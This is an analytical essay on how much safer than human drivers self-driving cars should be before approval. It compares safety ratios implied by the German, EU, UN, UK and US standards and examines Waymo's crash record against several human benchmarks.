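### Buyers who refuse slightly safer cars

Shariff and colleagues raise a different problem with the RAND result, which is that people may not use cars that are 10% safer even if a regulator allows them. Only 11% of their respondents would ride in one. The table below compares the sketch of early release with the responses in Shariff and colleagues' first study. Apart from the 11%, the percentages in the last column are the earlier estimates for one kind of respondent, so they are only a rough guide to the whole population.

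| Percent safer | Year | Share of miles in the sketch | Share willing to ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2020 | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 2027 | 15% | 24% |
| 75% | 2032 | 24% | 70% |
| 90% | 2035 | 30% | 77% |

At every stage, more people are willing to ride than the scenario requires. RAND's scenario already assumes that most buyers are sceptical at first, so adoption takes 40 years. The objection would be much stronger if the cars improved slowly, because adoption would stall at around a tenth of the population. People who would accept a ride may also not want to buy the car.

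Consumer reluctance is a poor reason for a high legal threshold. If nobody buys a car that is 10% safer, allowing it does no harm, and if some people do buy it, the others don't need a law to stop them from buying it. Reluctance lowers the expected number of lives saved by early release, but it isn't evidence of how bad a death by machine is.

### More miles and safer human drivers

Self-driving cars could also make travel cheaper and easier, so that people travel more. *Preparing a nation for autonomous vehicles* expects fewer vehicles per person but more miles overall, and the National Academies report concerns that the cars could worsen the problems of a transport system built on cheap car travel. If miles grow by a fraction g, self-driving cars cause (1 + g)(1 − p) times as many deaths as the human driving they replace. The safety gain disappears when

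1 + g = 1/(1 − p) = k.

Cars that are 10% safer save no lives on balance if people travel 11% more. In the example with 3,600 deaths, 15% more travel would raise the total to 4,140, and a regulator with w = 1 could refuse the cars. Cars that are 75% safer would save lives unless travel quadrupled. Added travel is therefore a reason to require more than a 10% improvement, but a weak reason to require 75%.

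The extra trips also benefit the people who take them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, counts this benefit and estimates that at 25% adoption, its middle grade of self-driving car would let older people travel 2.5 billion more miles a year, which is less than 0.1% of American driving. Pedestrians bear the added risk without the benefit of the trip, which passengers can weigh against their own risk, so a regulator concerned with bystanders should count deaths per year as well as deaths per mile.

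Human driving may improve as well. AAA Foundation's *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* estimates that driver-assistance systems already on sale will prevent nearly 250,000 American deaths from 2021 to 2050, or 22% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. If a human driver with these systems is 22% safer than one without them, a self-driving car that is only 10% safer than the unassisted driver will kill about 15% more people than the assisted one. The RAND model allows for such changes, but a legal threshold based on one year's drivers does not.

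### Improvement without wide deployment

Kalra and Groves thought waiting could save as many lives as early release only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, a condition they called implausible. They assumed the cars would learn mainly by driving more miles, and at the time developers had only small test fleets with trained safety drivers. Kalra compared the cars to new drivers, whom society lets onto the road at a fairly low standard because they need practice.

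This assumption looks weaker now. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared human drivers with the robotaxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo therefore seems to have passed the 75% mark for injuries after driving a tiny fraction of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The result comes from Waymo's own researchers, covers a few cities and does not establish the same improvement for deaths. Cars that private buyers could take anywhere, including onto icy rural roads, might still need far more driving experience.

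If cars can improve without wide deployment, waiting for a high threshold loses far fewer lives than RAND estimated, because developers can reach it sooner. Waiting still loses some lives, because adoption cannot start until the cars meet the threshold. In the sketch, cars that become 90% safer by 2035 without any deployment save about 350,000 fewer lives than cars released in 2020, even though both are equally safe from 2035 on. Waiting would save as many lives only if the later cars drove 80% of all miles within about 12 years of launch.

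Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early scenario, in which self-driving cars would now be six years into their rise to 80% of all miles. Waymo's total driverless mileage reached 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Developers repeatedly missed the dates by which they had promised cars, as Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* describes, so a strict safety threshold was not the only obstacle.

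A newer model starts from real-world data. Howe's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* describes this forecast of American road injuries, which Armaan Malhotra and Avery Nathens published in *JAMA Surgery*. In their most optimistic scenario, reported in Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, self-driving cars account for 10% of travel by 2035, cut the risk of injury by 80%, and prevent more than a million injuries. A rough check gives a similar number. The cars would prevent 8% of injuries in the final year and about 4% on average over a decade of steady growth, and 4% of 24 million injuries (ten years at the 2015 rate) is just under a million.

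The forecast estimates the benefit of adoption if the cars are already very safe, so it does not test RAND's claim that cars only 10% safer should go on sale. Its estimate of how many injuries would happen without the cars also has wide margins of error. This is understandable given recent history, since the National Safety Council notes that US road deaths rose sharply after 2016, while preliminary estimates put 2025 at the lowest level since 2019. The 80% reduction depends on data that companies choose to publish, and Malhotra told Carmody (2026) that regulators should keep encouraging them to report it openly.

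## Legal standards that compare machines with human drivers

Governments have to decide whether to allow a self-driving car before it has a long crash record. Most of the standards they have written or proposed compare the car with a human driver. Some use an average driver and others a careful one, which largely determines how safe the car must be.

### Positive risk balance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, published twenty ethical rules for automated driving. Under rule 2, licensing is justifiable only if the technology promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Engineers and regulators now call this requirement positive risk balance.

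If human drivers would cause harm H and the machines that replace them would cause harm M, the rule requires

M < H, and therefore k = H/M > 1.

The rule uses a harm weight of 1. In a region where human drivers kill 100 people a year, a self-driving fleet would pass if it killed 99. With a weight of 4.5, it could kill no more than 22.

The commission knew that people might distrust the cars. It compared this distrust with the early fear of electronically controlled lifts and thought nobody should dismiss it as naive, but it did not require an extra safety margin because of it. Under rule 3, unavoidable remaining risks are no obstacle if the balance of risks is positive. Under rule 6, introducing the technology may even be a moral duty if it would prevent harm. The commission did object to forcing people to use self-driving cars, because it considered driving oneself part of personal freedom.

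In 2020, a European Commission expert group took up the same idea. Its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, also worked on the surveys of American riders. *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021), by the group's rapporteur, describes the results. The group's first recommendation was that the cars should reduce physical harm. The group wanted each new model or software update to be an improvement, so that a company could not offset a bad model with a good one. Also in 2020, the International Organization for Standardization added positive risk balance to its engineering guidance in a technical report, ISO TR 4804.

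The European group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be as well protected as other road users, which can require a ratio well above 1. Suppose that pedestrians in some city are twice as likely as car occupants to die in traffic over the same distance. If self-driving cars make occupants twice as safe (k = 2), they must make pedestrians four times as safe (k = 4) for both groups to face the same risk. This demand would correct an inequality that already exists with human drivers, without placing a premium on harm done by machines.

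### How engineers measure the balance

Rule 2 refers to what a system "promises", so a manufacturer has to show the benefit before the car has a crash record. In 2022, engineers in Germany adapted a procedure for self-driving cars that European regulators had developed for medicines. Makers of new drugs and new cars both have limited data before launch, must tell users about unwanted effects, and have to keep monitoring the product afterwards. Under the procedure, the manufacturer defines the problem, the objectives and the alternatives, then estimates the consequences, trade-offs and uncertainties. The regulator decides how much risk to tolerate and whether the decision is consistent with earlier ones.

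The engineers begin with the human benchmark. If passenger cars drive m kilometres a year on German motorways and have n crashes, the average distance between crashes is

d = m/n.

The count depends on which crashes the engineers consider relevant. For a system that drives at up to 130 km/h, they include a human driver's crash at 180 km/h, since the system would have prevented it by driving more slowly. They also include crashes that were another driver's fault. They would leave out crashes in heavy snow if the system doesn't operate in snow, but national statistics are often not detailed enough to separate those crashes out.

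Even a well-chosen benchmark varies from year to year. The distance between fatal crashes on German motorways ranged from 591 to 782 million kilometres, so two companies building the same car could face targets that differ by a third, depending on the year used. The engineers therefore average five years and set the target two standard deviations above the average. If the yearly figures were spread evenly over that range, the target would be about 830 million kilometres, or 1.2 times the average (k = 1.2).

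They recommend a further margin for uncertainty about sensors and rare situations, and note that drug developers use a factor of 10 when data on dosage are poor. That factor is at least twice the ratio of between four and five from the Tianjin survey. But it would allow for uncertainty about the true risk, like m in the earlier formulas, and would not be a harm weight. Engineers would reduce it as data arrived.

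Crashes also differ in severity. The engineers calculate separate benchmarks for deaths and for lesser injuries, and they leave out monetary costs because they read the commission as ruling these out. This works if the car does better at every level of severity. Suppose instead that human drivers cause 10 deaths and 1,000 injuries, while the car would cause 8 deaths and 1,050 injuries. If one death is as bad as v injuries, the car reduces total harm when

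2v > 50, and therefore v > 25.

The commission considered deaths worse than injuries but gave no value for v, so a regulator can't tell whether this car has a positive risk balance.

Real crashes come too slowly to settle the matter. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 cars a year and each drives 5,000 km a year on motorways in automated mode, then at human crash rates the cars would have only about 280 crashes in five years, 33 of them with injuries. The engineers therefore simulate traffic, once with a model of a human driver and once with the automated system. They measure how often each gets into a type of situation (f) and how likely it is to crash there (p), and add up the results:

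k = Σ(f × p for human drivers) / Σ(f × p for the machine).

A 2023 study compared a simulated human driver with a hypothetical system that drives itself on motorways but may ask the person inside to take over. The system crashed 57% less often than the human when another car cut in, but only 11.5% less often when passing a motorway entrance. It did no better than the human, or slightly worse, when a pedestrian crossed the motorway or there was a traffic jam ahead, although its crashes with pedestrians were less severe. It also caused a new kind of crash by braking to a halt in its lane when nobody took over.

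All these figures depend on the model of the human driver. If the simulated human brakes half a second later than real people do, the machine will look safer than it is. The engineers accept that simulation alone isn't enough, so the manufacturer keeps checking crashes after launch and corrects the system if the forecast was wrong.

### What a total can hide

The fleet in the earlier example would kill 40 people a year where human drivers kill 100, or 2.5 times as many. Suppose the deaths divide as follows.

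| People killed each year | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet | Safety ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

The fleet easily passes a test of total harm, though it kills 50% more pedestrians than human drivers do. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, quote a similar example from Goodall, in which 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians die. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they regard positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient, partly because a manufacturer can meet it by shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

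Raising the required ratio is a clumsy way to prevent this. If a group makes up a share s of the people human drivers kill, a test of the total guarantees that no more of them will die only if

k ≥ 1/s.

For pedestrians in the example, s is 20%, so the overall ratio would have to be at least 5. At k = 4, the fleet could still kill 25 people, all of them pedestrians. For a group that makes up 2% of deaths, the ratio would have to be 50. Requiring k ≥ 1 for each group is simpler, and Koopman and Widen read the European expert group's first recommendation this way.

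Testing each group separately is also a problem, because someone can always define another group. If a regulator tests twenty groups whose risk has not changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem worse off. The regulator should therefore choose a few groups before seeing the data. Pedestrians, cyclists and road workers are good candidates, because they bear the risk without riding in the car.

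Some problems barely show up in crash totals. Transport Topics reports that Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Streetsblog USA points out that crash statistics also miss cars that block ambulances. The delay can kill a patient even if the robotaxi hits no one. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, also warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons "risk masking important differences" among human drivers.

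### Benchmarks, negligence and uncertainty

The total can also mislead when it is compared with the wrong human benchmark. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A self-driving car that used only the safest roads could therefore look five times as safe as drivers on the most dangerous ones, while being no safer than a human on the same road. This fivefold difference is as large as the safety margin over human drivers that people seem to demand in surveys.

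Koopman and Widen describe another distortion, called a risk subsidy. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance in the cars now on the road, they would have 81 in new cars with automatic emergency braking. If switching on automated driving raises that number by 11%, the new cars have 90 crashes. They are 10% safer than existing traffic (k = 1.11), but less safe than the same cars with a person at the wheel (k = 0.9). The 11% comes from Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance system, so self-driving cars may not have the same problem. A regulator can still check for it by asking for both comparisons.

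Koopman and Widen also object to using a good average to excuse negligent driving. If a self-driving car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk, they would hold the manufacturer to the standard that applies to a human driver. A person who has saved 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also don't want regulators to look only at crashes where the machine is at fault, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver and never be legally to blame. The car should therefore do better than people both in crashes it causes and in all crashes it is involved in.

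Their argument is convincing for liability, since a victim's claim doesn't depend on how many other people the company has saved. It is weaker as a reason to keep a car off the road. In one of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a self-driving car rolled through a stop sign. If human drivers would have killed 100 pedestrians, banning these cars to punish the negligence behind 10 deaths would lead to 90 more. A regulator could let the cars keep driving but make the company pay for the 10 deaths and fix the software. None of this requires a premium on harm done by machines, because human drivers must also pay for their negligence.

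Uncertainty before release is harder to deal with. Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Even with no deaths, a new fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, 222 million miles, before one could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than the human one. Establishing a ratio of 4 would take 888 million miles. At Britain's lower rate of one death per 192 million miles, showing that k is above 1 would take about 575 million.

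These calculations assume that deaths happen independently and that the software stays the same. But one faulty update could cause a cluster of crashes in a single day, and a power cut that disables traffic lights could disrupt hundreds of cars at once. Years of good results would be little evidence about either risk. Koopman and Widen would therefore require manufacturers to follow the industry's own safety standards, which are voluntary under US law. The standards require a systematic search for hazards, including faults that could affect the whole fleet. Following them gives some reason to trust a forecast but doesn't measure k.

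Defenders of the German commission can reply that it meant rule 2 to be applied together with its other rules. Under rule 5, the cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Rule 9 forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. Rule 11 obliges manufacturers to monitor and improve cars already delivered, and rule 3 provides for official licensing and monitoring.

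These rules answer much of the criticism. The fleet that kills 30 pedestrians would probably fail rule 5 if better sensors or lower speeds could reduce those deaths. Rule 9 helps less than it first appears, because it concerns what a car does when a crash is unavoidable. A car that is bad at noticing pedestrians isn't programmed to sacrifice anyone, so the rule doesn't cover it.

In its reasoning for rule 9, the Ethics Commission goes further than the rule's wording. It says that programming a car to minimize the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure". The programming would then have been in everyone's interest before anyone knew who would be hurt, as with compulsory vaccination. It was not in the interest of the pedestrians in the example. Taken literally, "equal measure" would also rule out programming that made occupants eight times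 as safe and pedestrians twice as safe, though both groups gain. Requiring only that everyone's risk falls makes more sense.

Together, the commission's rules are therefore stricter than positive risk balance, but only rule 2 implies a ratio. A manufacturer that cites only rule 2 is relying on the least demanding part of the report.

### Careful drivers as the benchmark

Average death rates include drunk and distracted driving, so several newer standards compare the machine with a careful and competent driver instead. To see what this does to the ratio, suppose that careless or impaired driving accounts for a share t of all miles and a share q of all deaths. The remaining drivers are safer than average by a factor of

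k = (1 − t)/(1 − q).

If 10% of driving is careless and causes half of all deaths, a careful driver is 1.8 times (0.9/0.5) as safe as the average. These numbers are invented, and no government has published official ones. In Britain, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020, so a driver who prevented all of those would be about 8 times as safe as the average. Careful drivers still make mistakes and can't prevent everyone else's, so they must be well below 8 times as safe.

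#### Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles intended to ensure that authorized cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without those cars. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for people.

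The second aim is a demanding form of positive risk balance. It concerns road safety as a whole, so it should include any deaths from extra travel. Its benchmark is what would otherwise have happened, which rises as human-driven traffic becomes safer. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. If it managed this without self-driving cars and traffic stayed the same, a self-driving car would need a ratio of nearly 2.9 against today's drivers to match the drivers of 2035.

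The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes how the government arrived at its standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had proposed three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

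The department proposes to require only that self-driving cars be as safe as careful human drivers. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that a stricter British rule could delay cars that are expected to save lives. But it also reports research by DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

But the department hasn't defined its own standard in a measurable way either. The draft principles cover controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

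Testing behaviour is useful because an examiner can do it before release, and because a car that runs red lights will fail whatever its average crash rate. The department assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will become safer, but this doesn't necessarily follow. A human who passes a driving test has shown general skills that usually carry over to an unfamiliar junction, while software can pass hundreds of tests and then fail in a situation no human would find difficult. The Act partly addresses this problem by also requiring the government to assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

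None of this is fully in force. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, said the consultation would end on 9 September 2026 and the final principles would go to Parliament in 2027. The complete framework is due in late 2027, according to a government letter summarized by Beyond the Vote (2026).

#### The UN, the EU and Germany

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted international rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the cars on the road. The rules also exclude systems that learn as they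 drive, so the tested software stays unchanged until the next update.

The start date is less clear. UN News (2026) expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, while the British consultation, published shortly before the vote, gave early 2027 as the expected date. The two dates may refer to different instruments. Adoption by the UN doesn't make the rules binding everywhere. Canada, for example, has to write them into its own law.

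The EU had used a similar benchmark since 2022. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU Regulation 2022/1426 and an earlier UN regulation, No. 157, both define unreasonable risk as more risk than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Neither regulation defines risk itself or gives a crash rate for the careful driver. The EU rules tie the comparison to the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, which prevents some unfair comparisons between easy and dangerous roads. EU approval generally relies on UN regulations, so No. 185 will probably influence the European rules.

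Germany's own 2022 ordinance is much less consistent. As Nolte and colleagues show, one provision prohibits a significant danger to life beyond the general risk typical of local traffic, which implies a k of about 1. Another requires test cases that can show the car is safer than human-driven vehicles, so k must be above 1. Elsewhere the ordinance requires that the cars not endanger life and limb at all, which no car can achieve because k would have to be infinite. The researchers warn that these contradictions leave manufacturers unsure what they have to prove, and some may learn this only through litigation.

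#### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no regulator has to approve a new car before it goes on sale. The federal rules set requirements for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not for how well the car drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those rules, can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. That standard limits how dangerous a car can be, but it doesn't specify how safe the car must be relative to a human driver.

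On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced that it was accelerating work on national performance standards. Its *Cutting red tape safely fast track automated vehicle* says it has "initiated" their development. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group, so binding standards may not arrive before 2029. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a month before the announcement, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a federal safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles. A bill before Congress would also create enforceable performance standards, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but it mainly covers how the cars behave around emergency services.

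### The ratio each standard implies

The table gives each standard as a safety ratio relative to the average driver. In these ratios, c is how many times safer a careful and competent driver is than the average driver. None of the standards specifies a value for c.

| Standard | Implied safety ratio | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, rule 2 | Just above 1 | Advice from 2017 |
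| EU expert group | Above 1 for each new model, and higher for pedestrians if they are to have equal protection | Advice from 2020 |
| German ordinance | 1, above 1 or infinite, depending on the provision | Adopted in 2022 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | At least c | Adopted in 2022 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least c | Adopted in June 2026, with conflicting start dates |
| UK Act and draft principles | At least c, and enough to make British roads safer overall | Act passed in 2024, principles still in draft |
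| US performance standards | None yet | Development under way |

No standard in the table requires a car to be four or five times as safe as the average human driver. A standard based on a careful driver could come close to that if careful drivers are that much safer than average, but the extra safety would come from the choice of benchmark driver. The harm weight would still be 1, because the car would have to match a good human driver, and a death would count the same whether the car or the human caused it.

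Whether a car meets a legal standard can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. A car that is 20% safer than the average driver (k = 1.25) would satisfy rule 2 of the German commission. But if careful drivers are 1.8 times as safe as average, the car would cause 44% more harm than a careful driver over the same distance, so it would fall short of the British, EU and UN standards. In the United States, no federal standard would require the manufacturer to compare the car with human drivers before selling it.

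## What deployed robotaxis show

No American rule requires manufacturers to compare their cars with human drivers, but Waymo does. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone and 82% fewer that injured anyone. These reductions correspond to safety ratios (k) of about 20 and 5.6.

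Both are above the best-known public threshold, the Tianjin survey's "four to five times as safe", but that threshold was for deaths, and Waymo publishes no separate figure for them. For injuries, Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted a ratio of only 2.4 in Tianjin and 4.0 in South Korea.

### The counts behind the percentages

The counts below follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The 95% ranges account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

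| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Safety ratio (k) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 19 | 7 to 94 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 13 | 6 to 33 |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 7 | 4 to 16 |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 5 | 3 to 12 |

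The twentyfold reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes. A fourth would have lowered the ratio from 19 to 14.5. Rounding also affects the ratio. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes, a ratio of 17, and the extra percentage point raises it to 20. The figure for all injuries is much more certain.

Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists matter most for the price of harm to bystanders, and the robotaxi results for both groups are good. Waymo's cars seem to have reduced pedestrian injuries more than injuries overall.

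Waymo's cars improve least on human drivers in front-to-rear crashes, where one vehicle runs into the back of another. They had 88 injury crashes of this kind, while human drivers would be expected to have 169, or 1.9 times as many. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes, against 404 expected from human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

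### The insurance institute's study

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They used the crash reports that operators must file with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Until 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, but human drivers leave about a third of their injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this by scaling up the human injury rate. The IIHS researchers instead read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash.

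Of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 159 were judged serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, so the human rate was about 3.1 times as high, with a 95% range of 2.5 to 4.

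Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports this result as roughly 65% fewer crashes "last year". Both the paper and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) give 68%, and the data end in 2024. Using 65% would lower the ratio of human to Waymo crash rates only from 3.1 to 2.9.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, or a ratio of 5.3, which is close to Waymo's own figure. But they counted only 14 such crashes. The reports for seven others lacked information on how badly anyone was hurt, and if all seven caused injuries, the ratio would be about 3.5. The two results are also not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

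The researchers think their method was, if anything, unfair to Waymo, because only 68% of the reports they had marked as clearly worth a call to the police mentioned police involvement. But so did 16% of the much larger group they had judged too minor for a call. Adding up all the groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its ratio for all crashes would fall to 2.8. This adjustment may be too harsh on Waymo, since police may respond to minor robotaxi crashes that they would ignore if ordinary cars were involved.

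The study also bears on Koopman and Widen's concern about robotaxis that brake for no visible reason. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore found no sign that robotaxis like Waymo's are hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

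### Which human drivers, and where

The human benchmark affects the ratio more than Waymo's driving does. The table below gives injury crashes per million miles in each city. The last column is the institute's human injury rate divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark used by Waymo | Safety ratio (k) | Institute's human rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
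| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 1.96 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10 | 1.87 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.2 | 2.09 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7.9 | not studied |

Waymo's rate in its worst city is 1.7 times its rate in its best, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A regulator who required the human benchmark to be at least 4.5 times Waymo's rate would therefore approve the cars in three cities and reject them in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

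The two human benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times the adjusted institute rate. This is probably mainly because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the institute used the whole urban area. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's approach is probably the fairer comparison for taxis that work downtown. But switching to the institute's rate in San Francisco alone would cut Waymo's overall injury ratio from 5.6 to 3.4.

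In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objects that the average driver is a weak standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and twelve-year-old cars without the latest safety features. The age of the cars seems to explain only a little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Over the same distance, human-driven vehicles in general would therefore have 12.5 times as many of these claims as Waymo's cars, and recent models 10 times as many.

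Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than the average driver doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Still, careful drivers would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate. If they are 1.8 times as safe, as in the earlier invented example, Waymo's cars are about three times as safe as careful drivers.

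Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers. Miller (2026) quotes a claim by Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller calls the claim wrong. Waymo's published record contains three serious crashes, none in New York, so it is a poor basis for a confident comparison in either direction.

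### Empty cars, new software and other operators

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but robotaxis often drive empty between rides. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown injury outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty-car crashes had the same share as the crashes with passengers, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and Waymo's injury ratio would drop from 5.6 to about 4.

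These numbers are small, and Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%. Empty seats can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries either. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add traffic.

Waymo understates how much driving could grow before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. The company says the growth would have to exceed 80%. But for cars with 80% fewer crashes per mile, driving would have to grow by more than 400%, to over five times its current level.

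Software changes are a more serious problem for the safety record. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that each update, and each change in the cars' surroundings, may make earlier experience irrelevant. Waymo pools all its driverless miles, including those driven by older versions of its software. From April to June 2026, its cars drove about 51 million miles and had roughly 28 injury crashes. If a bad update had doubled the number of crashes in those months, the published reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

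Waymo replies that it tests every new version before release and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyze. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, finds the similar results across cities reassuring. Those results are some evidence against a hidden decline in safety, but quarterly figures for each city would be stronger evidence.

Results from older software may not establish whether new software is safe, as Waymo's school bus violations show. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. According to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked in November 2026, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations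 since March 2026.

Crash statistics also miss some near disasters. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that a Waymo stopped on a railway crossing in San Diego in November 2026 as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt, so the injury count excludes the incident. The driverless record also excludes harm during testing with a person at the wheel. Engadget cites workplace records showing dozens of injuries in a single year to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Many of these injuries came from sudden braking.

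Waymo's ratios can't be applied to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, but couldn't calculate a comparable rate because only Waymo published the mileage they needed. Engadget says Tesla's robotaxis had more crashes than human drivers during their introduction in Austin. A regulator who licensed all robotaxis based on Waymo's record would be approving competitors that haven't shown they are as safe.

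### Too few miles to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may not be enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If human drivers cause F deaths per mile, a fleet with the same death rate would get through n miles without one with probability

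e^(−F × n).

For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%. That gives

n = ln(20)/F, or about 3/F.

Using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Koopman gets 300 million using a rate of 1 per 100 million, and Koopman and Widen get 222 million because they assume a higher human death rate.

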